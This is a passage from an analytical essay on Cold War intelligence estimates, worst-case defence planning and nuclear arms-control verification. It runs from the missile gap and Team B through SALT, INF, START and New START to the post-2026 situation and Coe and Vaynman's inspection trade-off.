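| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' projection for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Air Force intelligence went further, and as late as June 1961 projected 1,450 Soviet launchers by mid-1966. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 from 1963 to 1965.

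The last two figures come from *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a review of the CIA's Cold War estimates by Raymond Garthoff, a former analyst at the agency. Garthoff blames the exaggeration on a shortage of information and on assumptions that leaned towards the worst case. Analysts thought this prudent because an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean preparing more than necessary. Nobody had asked policymakers whether they wanted to plan for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, so the analysts sometimes made that choice for them by hedging.

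The agencies had evidence that the programme was small. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July, but by August 1959 there had been only 15. Roland Inlow, who ran a missile branch at the CIA, worked out that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and his colleagues could find no sign of them. By April 1960 analysts had gone through about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence, which was possible because spy planes had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union. But if analysts always explain a lack of evidence this way, further searching can never lead them to lower their estimate.

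Beginning in 1961, satellite photographs and documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, mostly settled the matter. That September the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's edition of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now projected 75 to 125 for mid-1963, when the true figure was 91. The Soviets had decided to build only a handful of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, later told the broadcaster WGBH, in *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that the United States had clearly been ahead in nuclear forces at the time.

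Parkinson and Potter trace the U-2 spy flight of 1 May 1960 directly to the missile gap controversy. The Soviets shot the plane down, and the flights over their territory ended. A fear that came from too little information therefore led the United States to lose one of its best sources.

The scare also affected what the United States built. In the *Mutual Deterrence* speech of September 1967, McNamara said that American security "depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". He explained that in 1961 the Soviets had few missiles but could have built many. He had no evidence that they planned to, but the United States greatly enlarged its own missile force as insurance. He said it would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. By the time of the speech, it had 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land and 656 Polaris launchers on submarines. Soviet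 ICBMs rose to 1,371 by 1970. It is hard to say how much of that rise was a reaction to the American build-up, but Garthoff complains that American analysts hardly considered the possibility and treated Soviet plans as if American policy could not change them.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s some members of the board that advised the president on intelligence thought the official estimates were too complacent. They had some reason to, because the agencies had overcorrected after the missile gap. In 1964, for instance, they had projected that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970, which was at most about half the true number. In 1976 George Bush, then head of the CIA, let a panel of outside critics, which became known as Team B, see the same secret data as the official analysts and write a rival estimate.

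Team B concluded that the Soviets might well expect to achieve, within ten years, enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Garthoff compares its more specific claims with what happened:

| Team B's judgement in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | 235 |
| A mobile system for shooting down missiles | The Soviets did not field one |
| SS-20 medium-range missiles might become ICBMs | They upgraded none |
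| Civilian needs unlikely to restrain strategic forces | Leaders had just slowed military spending and did not speed it up for nine years |

Team B was also alarmed that American intelligence had found no Soviet work on ways of tracking submarines other than by sound. Garthoff thinks this should have been reassuring. Because Team B assumed hostile intent, it treated the lack of evidence as a warning, as the Air Force had done with the missing launch sites.

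In its main report, which was about Soviet objectives, Team B assumed the worst about intentions and interpreted Soviet weapons accordingly. It asserted, for example, that the Soviet build-up certainly exceeded what deterrence required. Garthoff answers that the United States, which said it wanted only deterrence, had built larger forces. The Soviets added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers from 1968 to 1972, but the United States had added 1,060 in the five years before that. Analysts could interpret a build-up of this size as deterrence or as a sign of larger aims, depending on what they already believed about the country.

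Garthoff is a severe critic writing with hindsight, but he accepts that there was room for debate about Soviet aims in 1976. He finds that the panel had little direct effect on later estimates, although it encouraged the military agencies to keep dissenting and the press soon reported the panel's conclusions.

### October 1973

Worst-case planning would have served Israel much better than its intelligence service's judgement in October 1973. In the days before the war, Israeli officers watched Egyptian troops and bridging equipment gather along the Suez Canal and Syrian tanks opposite the Golan Heights. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, still told the government that war was unlikely. Egypt had held large exercises at the canal before. In the spring Israel had paid for a partial mobilisation against an attack that never came, and Zeira had doubted that alarm too. Egypt and Syria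 attacked on 6 October, before Israel had called up most of its reserves, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

Zeira's analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, recommends a similar inference in *The Prediction of Soviet Intentions*. He argues that having a capability doesn't show that a state intends to use it, but that lacking one can rule out an intention. If the Soviets had no missile accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos, for instance, they were probably not planning a first strike. But a missing capability rules out only the plans that need it, and in 1973 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had planned a smaller war than the one the Israelis had in mind. His army would cross the canal and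 hold a strip of land under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, which it already had.

Visible forces would have been a poor guide in some other crises. In 1969 some American analysts expected the Soviet Union to attack China because it could, but it did not. Garthoff lists four other occasions when American agencies watched Soviet forces gather but could not say whether Moscow would use them. The Soviets invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, but not Poland in 1980 or 1981.

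A country that can avoid a loss of 100 by spending 8 on mobilisation should mobilise in response to every such build-up unless fewer than about one in twelve ends in an attack. A rival can try to push the rate below that by holding frequent exercises, which is one reason a rule of always responding to visible forces is hard to keep up. But Israel did not need such a rule in October 1973, because a government that went by probability, and took "unlikely" to mean 10% rather than zero, would also have mobilised.

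### Forecasts of forces are forecasts of decisions

In January 1960 the American defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the missile gap had disappeared because analysts now asked what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senators asked why this approach had changed. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, answered that most of the change in the estimates came from new evidence.

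Estimates of Soviet capabilities had never been as free of judgments about intentions as the senators supposed. In the February 1960 estimate, the low projection was based on one factory making ICBMs and the high projection on two. The Soviets could presumably have assigned more factories to missiles, so choosing between one and two meant guessing what Soviet leaders wanted. Before the satellite photographs came in, even the count of missiles already in place depended partly on such judgments. In June 1961 the CIA explained that its estimate of current strength relied heavily on indirect evidence and insights from Soviet military thinking.

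Garthoff's figures show what happened when the guesses were wrong:

| Soviet weapon | Estimate | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800, projected in 1955–57 | At most 150 |
| Tanker aircraft | 850 by 1959, projected in 1954 | About 70 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 250, projected in 1960 | 709 by 1964 |
| ICBM launchers in mid-1970 | 400–700, projected in 1964 | 1,371 |

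The analysts did not always err towards the worst case. They overestimated the bombers and tankers that could threaten the United States, but underestimated the missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. Garthoff attributes this to their assuming that Soviet planners shared American priorities. Washington saw Europe as a secondary theatre, but the Soviets had hostile nuclear forces close to their borders. The ICBM projections of the 1960s were too low because analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles for "a satisfactory deterrent". Both mistakes were largely about what Soviet leaders wanted.

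Long-range forecasts are also difficult because the rival may not have decided what to build. The September 1961 estimate gave no number beyond mid-1963, partly because there was a good chance that Soviet leaders had not yet decided. The August 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate* had already noted that Soviet planning after 1961 would depend substantially on what retaliatory forces the United States built. An American official who used a long-range forecast to decide how many missiles to buy was therefore relying on a prediction of how the Soviets would respond to that decision.

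The idea of planning on capabilities alone came from the battlefield, where it makes more sense because a commander planning for next week faces an enemy whose forces are nearly fixed. According to Kehm, the US Army adopted it after the First World War because the earlier method, which started from the enemy's presumed mission, required too much clairvoyance. As Smith recalled in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, the CIA then borrowed heavily from military doctrine for its peacetime estimates. Those estimates looked years ahead, and in that time a government could build almost anything or nothing.

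Even the army's version, which asked officers to consider everything the enemy could do, also asked them to say which actions were more likely where they had evidence. Kehm reports that a Colonel Kirtland objected to deciding on capabilities alone, writing that a commander who did so would need a preponderance of force. Kirtland was writing about commanders and nations in general, but his objection is especially serious in an arms race, since two rivals cannot both have the preponderance.

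### Why careful governments still do it

The basic reason states watch each other's capabilities, according to Kirshner's *Classical Realism in World Politics*, is that conquest and even annihilation are possible and nobody can rule them out. But the same is true of many dangers that governments sensibly ignore. A stronger defence of worst-case planning depends on how long forces take to build and how bad the loss would be.

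Some of what looks like worst-case planning is ordinary planning over a longer period. Forces can take a decade to develop and then serve for twenty years, so the planner has to estimate the chance of an attack over those twenty years, when the rival may have different leaders. If the chance is 0.5% in any one year, it is about 9.5% over twenty years. The expected loss in the earlier example is then 9.5, so even a planner who goes by probability should spend the 8.

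Irreversible losses also change the calculation. An insurance company can go by averages because it will still be in business after a bad year, but a conquered state may never recover. If the loss were 10,000 units instead of 100, the defence would be worth buying at any probability above 0.08%. Nobody can estimate a great power's intentions that precisely, so a planner loses very little by ignoring probability. Jervis describes the debate over whether to develop the hydrogen bomb as a disagreement about how vulnerable the United States was. Supporters of a crash programme argued that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first, while opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead.

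A rival can also look for dangers the defender has dismissed. Unlike a storm, which is no more likely to strike a town that has neglected its sea wall, an enemy is more likely to attack where it finds a gap. The probability in the example therefore depends partly on the planning, and a government that leaves a gap because attack seems unlikely may make attack more likely.

These arguments are a much stronger justification for forces that can survive a surprise attack than for matching every weapon a rival might build. The point about lead times is also limited, because the rival needs years to build its forces too. If a rival needs six years to build a dangerous force, and the defender would notice within one year and could respond in four, the defender can wait for evidence of a buildup before responding. In September 1961 American analysts thought that a major Soviet programme of missile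 sites would have to start within the next year and that they would detect it. They could not have said this with much confidence before they had satellites.

### How bad is the worst case?

A planner who ignores probability needs some other way to decide which dangers to leave out, and capability alone doesn't provide one. For any threat an analyst describes, a colleague can think of a worse one, with more missiles, better accuracy or a secret weapon.

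In practice, officials planning for the worst case still make judgements about probability, though they don't call them that. McNamara spoke of a worst *plausible* case. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* describes forces large enough for the worst conditions "that can be reasonably postulated". The words "plausible" and "reasonably" limit which threats count, but they don't specify how likely a threat has to be. Two officials who both say they are planning for the worst case can therefore disagree about which threats are likely enough to count, and so want forces of very different sizes, without ever discussing that disagreement.

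Margins also multiply when several people add them separately. Suppose the best estimate of a rival's force is 100 missiles. An analyst who wants to be safe reports 150, and a planner who takes 150 as the best estimate adds another 50% and prepares for 225. The final figure is more than double the original, and the official who approves the budget may not know that it includes any margin.

The American response to Soviet missile defences shows how far such hedging can go. In the late 1960s, American estimates allowed for as many as 7,000 Soviet anti-missile launchers. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* said that the United States must offset "actual or potential changes" in Soviet forces. The measures it listed included faster development of the Poseidon submarine missile and production of Minuteman III, a missile with several warheads that could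 overwhelm a defence. The Soviet Union built only one missile defence system, around Moscow, and agreed in 1974 to limit it to 100 launchers. But the United States had begun fitting multiple warheads in 1970 and kept adding them. By 1980 it had 9,200 warheads on its long-range forces, compared with the Soviet Union's 6,000.

In the same speech, which also appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara warned of an "action-reaction phenomenon" in nuclear weapons. If the United States built a heavy missile defence, he said, the Soviets would have a strong motive to add enough missiles to cancel it. His own multiple warheads were this kind of reaction to a Soviet defence that was still mostly hypothetical.

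Measures designed for the worst case may also be ineffective or even harmful against a lesser threat, according to *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005), which revisits a list of common errors that Garthoff drew up in 1978. For example, a government that responds to a border raid with forces built for a world war may escalate the conflict into one.

Planners can best limit a worst case by working out what the rival can physically do in a given time, such as how many missiles its factories can make or how quickly it can build a launch site. The answer still depends on how much of its economy the rival would devote to arms, but it rules out much of what planners could imagine, and a treaty that caps missiles can narrow the range further.

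## Why nuclear treaties counted launchers and missiles

A treaty that caps a rival's missiles lets planners prepare for fewer missiles, but only if they can check that the rival is keeping to the cap. Negotiators have therefore chosen what to limit partly based on what they could count. For a long time, American and Soviet negotiators counted launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles, and left out the warheads that would do the damage.

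### Fitting the limit to the means of checking it

Michael Gleason, a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, describes treaty-making as a loop. Negotiators propose a limit and ask whether satellites and other national technical means could monitor it. If not, they ask whether each side would admit the other's inspectors, at some risk to its secrets. If the answer is still no, they revise the limit and repeat the process. The 1963 test ban, for example, left out underground explosions, which could be mistaken for earthquakes on the sensors of the time.

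Monitoring doesn't have to catch every violation for such treaties to work. According to Gleason, the United States has asked for "effective" verification, meaning it could detect in time any cheating that might alter its strategic position. Better technology also gives negotiators more options. By 1968 American officials trusted their satellites enough to begin negotiating missile limits without demanding inspections.

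Verification can also be a pretext, and a treaty may leave something out because one side wanted to keep it. Gleason writes that the Reagan administration rejected limits on anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s mainly because they might have restricted its planned missile defences in space, but told the public that the obstacle was verification.

### The freeze of 1972

The Interim Agreement of May 1972 was one of the two accords that make up *SALT I*, the result of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to start building any more fixed land-based launchers for ICBMs after 1 July. They also capped submarines and their missile tubes. The silo figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and the others from the agreement's protocol:

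| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missile tubes on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet limits were higher because the agreement froze launcher numbers while the Soviets were still adding launchers. Their ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*, while the United States had added no launchers since 1967.

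Silos were easy to monitor by satellite because they are large, take a lot of digging and do not move. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Warheads were much harder to count. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a study for the US Congress, explains that once a missile is in its launcher, only physical inspection can establish how many warheads it carries. Lowenthal attributes the decision to limit launchers partly to what each side could monitor. The United States also had a motive for leaving warheads out, because it was ahead in fitting several to one missile.

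The agreement also left out bombers and mobile land-based missiles. The Americans had wanted to ban the mobile missiles but dropped the demand, and declared unilaterally that deploying any would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

A dispute over "heavy" missiles shows how a limit can fail even when it covers something visible. The parties agreed not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but they could not agree on what "heavy" meant. They did agree that silo dimensions would grow by no more than 10 to 15%, but a silo that is 15% wider and 15% deeper has 52% more volume. The Soviets then replaced the light SS-11 with the much larger SS-19. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, an article in the CIA's files, calls this an obvious circumvention. The replacement defeated the American purpose, but it violated only a definition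 of "heavy" that the Soviets had refused to accept.

### Missile defences and the test that gave them away

The other accord of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against long-range missiles. Each side could defend two areas (cut to one in 1974), with at most 100 interceptor missiles and 100 launchers in each. The treaty also required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, which would make them of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior.

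Interceptors were harder to define than silos because an anti-aircraft missile looks much like an interceptor and might, with improvements, do the same job. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* therefore covers any interceptor that a state builds and fields for missile defence, as well as any "of a type tested in an ABM mode". It also forbids giving other missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles. Outsiders can often see a test, but they can't easily see what role a designer has in mind. A state could build a forbidden capability without testing it, but its generals would have little reason to trust it. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, told the Senate in 1979 that a weapon needs 20 to 30 tests before anyone can consider it reliable.

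The treaty didn't define "tested in an ABM mode." The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) lists the criteria the United States announced unilaterally. An interceptor met these criteria if its target flew like a strategic missile, if it flew as part of a test of an ABM interceptor or radar at the same test range, or if it climbed too high for use against aircraft. The two governments adopted a joint definition in 1978 but kept its details secret.

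By the 1990s, range no longer clearly separated strategic missiles from regional ones. The Interim Agreement had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic, but China now had a regional missile that could fly 3,500. An American defence against regional missiles might therefore count as an ABM system. In 1997 the United States and Russia agreed to exempt systems with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second, provided that their test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres a second and no further than 3,500 kilometres. Each country still had to judge for itself whether its systems with faster interceptors complied. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

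### Banning a whole class

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is easier to check than a quota because finding a single banned missile proves a violation. If a state may keep 100 missiles, an inspector who finds one has to account for all the others to know whether the state is cheating.

Satellites were not enough, because many of the Soviet missiles were mobile. The parties agreed to inspections to confirm their initial declarations, visits at short notice, and further visits when a site closed. Inspectors could also watch the entrances and exits of certain facilities. The Soviets had walked out of the talks in November 1983, and Gleason credits the later agreement partly to the trust that Reagan and Gorbachev built at their 1986 Reykjavik summit. That trust was limited, since each side still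 wanted to watch the other destroy its missiles.

The treaty did not cover similar missiles on ships and aircraft. It also bound only its two parties, so Britain and France kept their nuclear forces and China could still build the missiles the parties had given up.

### Counting warheads without seeing them

To limit warheads on missiles they could not look inside, negotiators agreed to assume a number. SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but never ratified, treated certain missiles as carrying the most warheads that anyone had seen them release in tests. Lowenthal worked out what a strict version of this rule would do:

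| Missile | Number of missiles | Most warheads tested on one | Warheads deployed | Warheads under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | 550 | 7 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon (US) | 320 | 14 | 2,880–3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 (Soviet) | 308 | 14 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

In 1982 President Reagan proposed limiting each side to 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, with no more than 2,500 of them on ICBMs. Under the strict rule, which counted every missile as carrying its maximum number of warheads, the United States could have kept only 357 of its 550 Minuteman IIIs, even if it had scrapped every other ICBM. The rule would also have encouraged each side to load its missiles fully, since loading fewer warheads would not have lowered its count. Lowenthal worried that the resulting small forces would present fewer targets and so make a first strike more tempting.

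The *START I Treaty* of 1991 relaxed the rule. The parties recorded an agreed number of warheads for each existing type of missile in a shared database, and generally used the highest number tested only for new types. They also closed a loophole by counting a simulated release of a warhead during a test as a real one. Under these counting rules, each side could have up to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 of the warheads on ballistic missiles.

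A party could also lower the number of warheads counted for a missile by removing some, within limits. But if it removed more than two, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one, because otherwise it could have put the warheads back quickly.

START had a separate counting rule for bombers. It counted ten warheads for each of the first 150 US bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and eight for each of the first 180 Soviet ones. Other nuclear bombers counted as one warhead each, however many bombs they could carry. Because the count depended on equipment, the treaty required bombers of the same type but with different roles to be distinguishable. SALT II, whose text the National Academies reprint, had already exempted aircraft from its bomber limits if "functionally related observable differences" indicated that they couldn't do a heavy bomber's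 job. The difference had to affect what the aircraft could do, so a missing bomb bay might qualify but different paint would not.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, stopped assuming how many warheads each missile carried. The State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* explains that the treaty counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles. Each side could have 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A separate limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

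Bombers were again the exception, because they do not normally have nuclear weapons on board. Counting actual loads would have given a total close to zero, so negotiators counted each bomber as one warhead, a rule the Arms Control Association describes as somewhat arbitrary. This made the totals misleading, and the Federation of American Scientists (2010) calculated that it would hide about 450 of 2,100 deployed American warheads and 860 of 2,600 Russian ones, a third of the Russian total. American officials said that they had wanted to count the real weapons but that Russia would not open the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. The negotiators then settled for counting aircraft, which they could check, as Gleason's loop would predict.

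These changes in how warheads were counted make it hard to compare treaties by their limits. The State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* puts the new warhead limit 74% below START's. That percentage does not measure how many weapons either side gave up, because START's 6,000 warheads were partly assumed and New START's 1,550 were mostly real.

### Time to notice and time to respond

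A limit protects a country if it can detect a violation and respond before the violation matters:

Time to detect + time to respond < time the violation needs to matter

The START treaty counted a silo as holding a missile once its builders had dug the hole and poured the concrete, or 12 months after they began digging, whichever came first. A party could therefore exceed the treaty's limit well before it had a usable weapon.

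Whether a treaty and the satellites used to monitor it give a state adequate protection depends on what that state has in reserve. Suppose a silo takes 24 months to dig and equip with a working missile, and a state needs 200 extra missiles to gain a real advantage. If it can finish 200 a year, about the rate at which the Soviets were deploying ICBMs during the SALT talks, the last will be ready 36 months after digging begins. Suppose its rival takes six months to photograph the sites and agree on what they are. If the rival can respond only by building 200 silos at the same speed, it will be ready after 42 months, six months too late. If it can instead add warheads to missiles it already has, and this takes a year, it will be ready after 18 months, 18 months before the first state finishes.

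Adding warheads to existing missiles requires no new silos, which makes it both a good response to a violation and a dangerous violation itself. The 550 Minuteman IIIs in Lowenthal's table carried three warheads each but had flown with seven, so in principle they had room for 2,200 more. If satellites miss the added warheads, the violation could go undetected indefinitely, and the other side's ability to respond quickly would not help.

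The time to respond includes the time a government needs to decide, which can take longer than the engineering. The United States first raised concerns about a Russian breach of the INF Treaty in May 2013, judged in July 2014 that Russia was in violation, and did not withdraw until August 2019. Not every violation calls for a quick response. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in violation of New START but concluded that US security was not under threat.

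Deep cuts make the condition harder to meet. Lowenthal points out that as forces shrink, a cheater needs fewer hidden weapons to upset the balance. A secret force of 100 missiles with ten warheads each would equal 13% of an arsenal of 7,500 missile warheads, roughly the level in 1982, but 65% of an arsenal of 1,550.

### Did counting launchers move the race elsewhere?

Critics object that capping only what satellites can see shifts the competition to weapons features that are hidden from them. Putting multiple warheads on one missile is the obvious test of this objection. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, says that the United States developed multiple warheads about five years before the Soviet Union, that the talks placed no restrictions on them, and that the growth in warheads seriously undercut the launcher limits. By 1982 the 870 Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles alone carried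 at least 4,530 warheads, an average of more than five each.

The United States was already fitting multiple warheads to its missiles before the freeze, to offset possible Soviet missile defences, so the freeze did not start this race. The ABM Treaty then removed most of that reason, but the United States kept adding warheads. This fits the critics' view, because once neither side could build more silos, putting more warheads on each missile was one of the main ways left to expand.

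The launcher freeze still put a ceiling on the warhead race, though a very high one, because a warhead needs a missile to carry it. If the Soviets had kept adding 200 launchers a year for five years and filled them with SS-19s carrying six warheads each, they would have had 6,000 more warheads. Nobody knows whether they would have done so. The larger failure was how long negotiators took to deal with the warheads themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union had no ratified limit on warheads until START, and by then both had built thousands more.

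### After New START

New START expired in February 2026 and no treaty has replaced it. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits for a time but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August.

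On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that it gave no timetable. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But that morning Trump said that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons.

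The old method of setting equal limits works badly for China, the United States and Russia. China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A common limit of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal, while a limit of 600 would require the United States and Russia to give up nearly 90% of their warheads.

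The three governments can still count one another's silos by satellite. But New START's ban on interfering with monitoring satellites expired along with its limits, and a photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads are inside.

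## What inspection reveals and why dual use makes it harder

Checking what is inside a silo usually takes an inspector, who may see much more than the treaty covers. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to limiting arms, because access that would reassure one side would also show it where the other is weak.

Coe and Vaynman start by noting that arming is wasteful. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often have kept the same balance of power for less by agreeing on limits. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat in secret, but a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect it. With good enough monitoring, a government would not need to know its rival's intentions, because it would notice any cheating and could respond. Coe and Vaynman therefore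 ask why states so often refuse inspection.

### A deal that both sides would keep

In their model, two states have a dispute, for example over territory. One could arm, and the other, the monitor, wants to prevent this. In each round the monitor either offers a settlement or acts against its rival, perhaps by attacking it or building up its own forces. The rival decides whether to allow inspections and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still spend money on arming in secret. Each attempt has some chance of success. If one succeeds, both sides know about the new weapons, and the rival can demand a better settlement.

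Without a deal, the rival keeps the monitor out and arms, and the monitor may respond with an arms race or a war. Both could avoid these costs if the rival agreed not to arm in return for a better settlement. The rival will resist the temptation to cheat on such a deal only if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given round, τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is what the attempt costs. G is the value of the new weapons to the rival, compared with what it would have if the monitor punished it. S is what the deal saves the two sides together, and so the most that the monitor could offer as a reward for compliance. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The left side is the expected loss, since the rival forfeits its reward if the monitor detects the attempt or the new weapons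 appear. (This version leaves out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains.)

Suppose an attempt to cheat costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of producing weapons worth 120 units, so the expected gain is 11 units. If the deal saves 20 units, the monitor needs at least a 50% chance of detecting an attempt. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

A deal that depends on inspections must also meet a security requirement. The rival could throw the inspectors out and arm openly, which in the example would also have an expected gain of 11. The rival therefore needs at least 11 of the 20 units the deal saves, which leaves at most 9 for the monitor. If inspections revealed secrets worth more than 9 to the monitor in a war or an arms race, the monitor would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the deal. The rival can foresee this and would keep the inspectors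 out.

| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Expected loss from cheating | Value of secrets revealed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 5.6 | 0 | No deal, because cheating pays |
| Limited inspections | 60% | 12.8 | 6 | Deal |
| Inspections anywhere | 95% | 19.1 | 15 | No deal, because the monitor would exploit the secrets |

No agreement is possible if every level of access that would deter cheating also reveals too much. In the example, this would happen if even a 50% chance of detection required revealing secrets worth more than 9.

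In the model, the two states could always make a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, even if the rival could arm very quickly and the monitor could respond only slowly. This seems to contradict the rule that a state must be able to detect a violation and respond before it matters. Coe and Vaynman reason that the monitor would respond just as slowly without a deal, so it loses nothing by making one. That holds only if the deal itself does not slow the response, and a state that closes its missile factories because of a treaty may need years to reopen them.

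### Iraq and earlier cases

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. A deal in which Iraq proved it had disarmed and the United States left it alone would have been far better for both countries than the war.

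American intelligence could not have monitored such a deal with Iraq from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to have access to every site, including Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam also lived in the palaces, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so interviewing its staff about weapons could also have revealed how to kill him.

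Captured recordings show Saddam and senior officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces or to sites connected with Saddam's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but the evidence was weak. If 90% of regimes with hidden weapons would refuse such visits, and 80% of regimes that had none but feared a coup would also refuse, a refusal would raise the estimated probability of hidden weapons from 50% to only about 53%.

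Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without this trade-off. Their conclusion assumes that Washington mainly wanted to disarm Iraq. If it also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, even perfect inspections might not have prevented the war.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because nobody could hide a battleship during the years it took to build. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and conscription let states expand their armies fast, so any limits would have required inspections, which Britain refused to allow. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level" that was acceptable only while other countries did not know about it. The British worried most that France would see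 how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. This differs slightly from the danger in the model, since France was a partner and would not have used the information to attack.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off, as they did in the talks that led to the INF Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could also help by reporting only whether a state was complying, but a state might not trust such an inspector, given the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq.

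The arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but they are only three settings, and Coe and Vaynman chose them.

### Distinguishability and integration

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe that almost every military technology also has civilian uses, and they compare technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how its makers develop it, where its owners deploy it and how fast they could convert the civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is.

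If military and civilian uses look alike, the monitor needs more access to detect cheating. If a technology is everywhere, each visit reveals more about things the treaty doesn't cover, either because they use the same technology or because they are in the same building. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, poor distinguishability raises the minimum access that would deter cheating, while high integration lowers the maximum that the inspected state can afford to give. The two dimensions produce four combinations:

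| | Niche technology | Widespread technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: fixed long-range missiles since about 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft, artillery |
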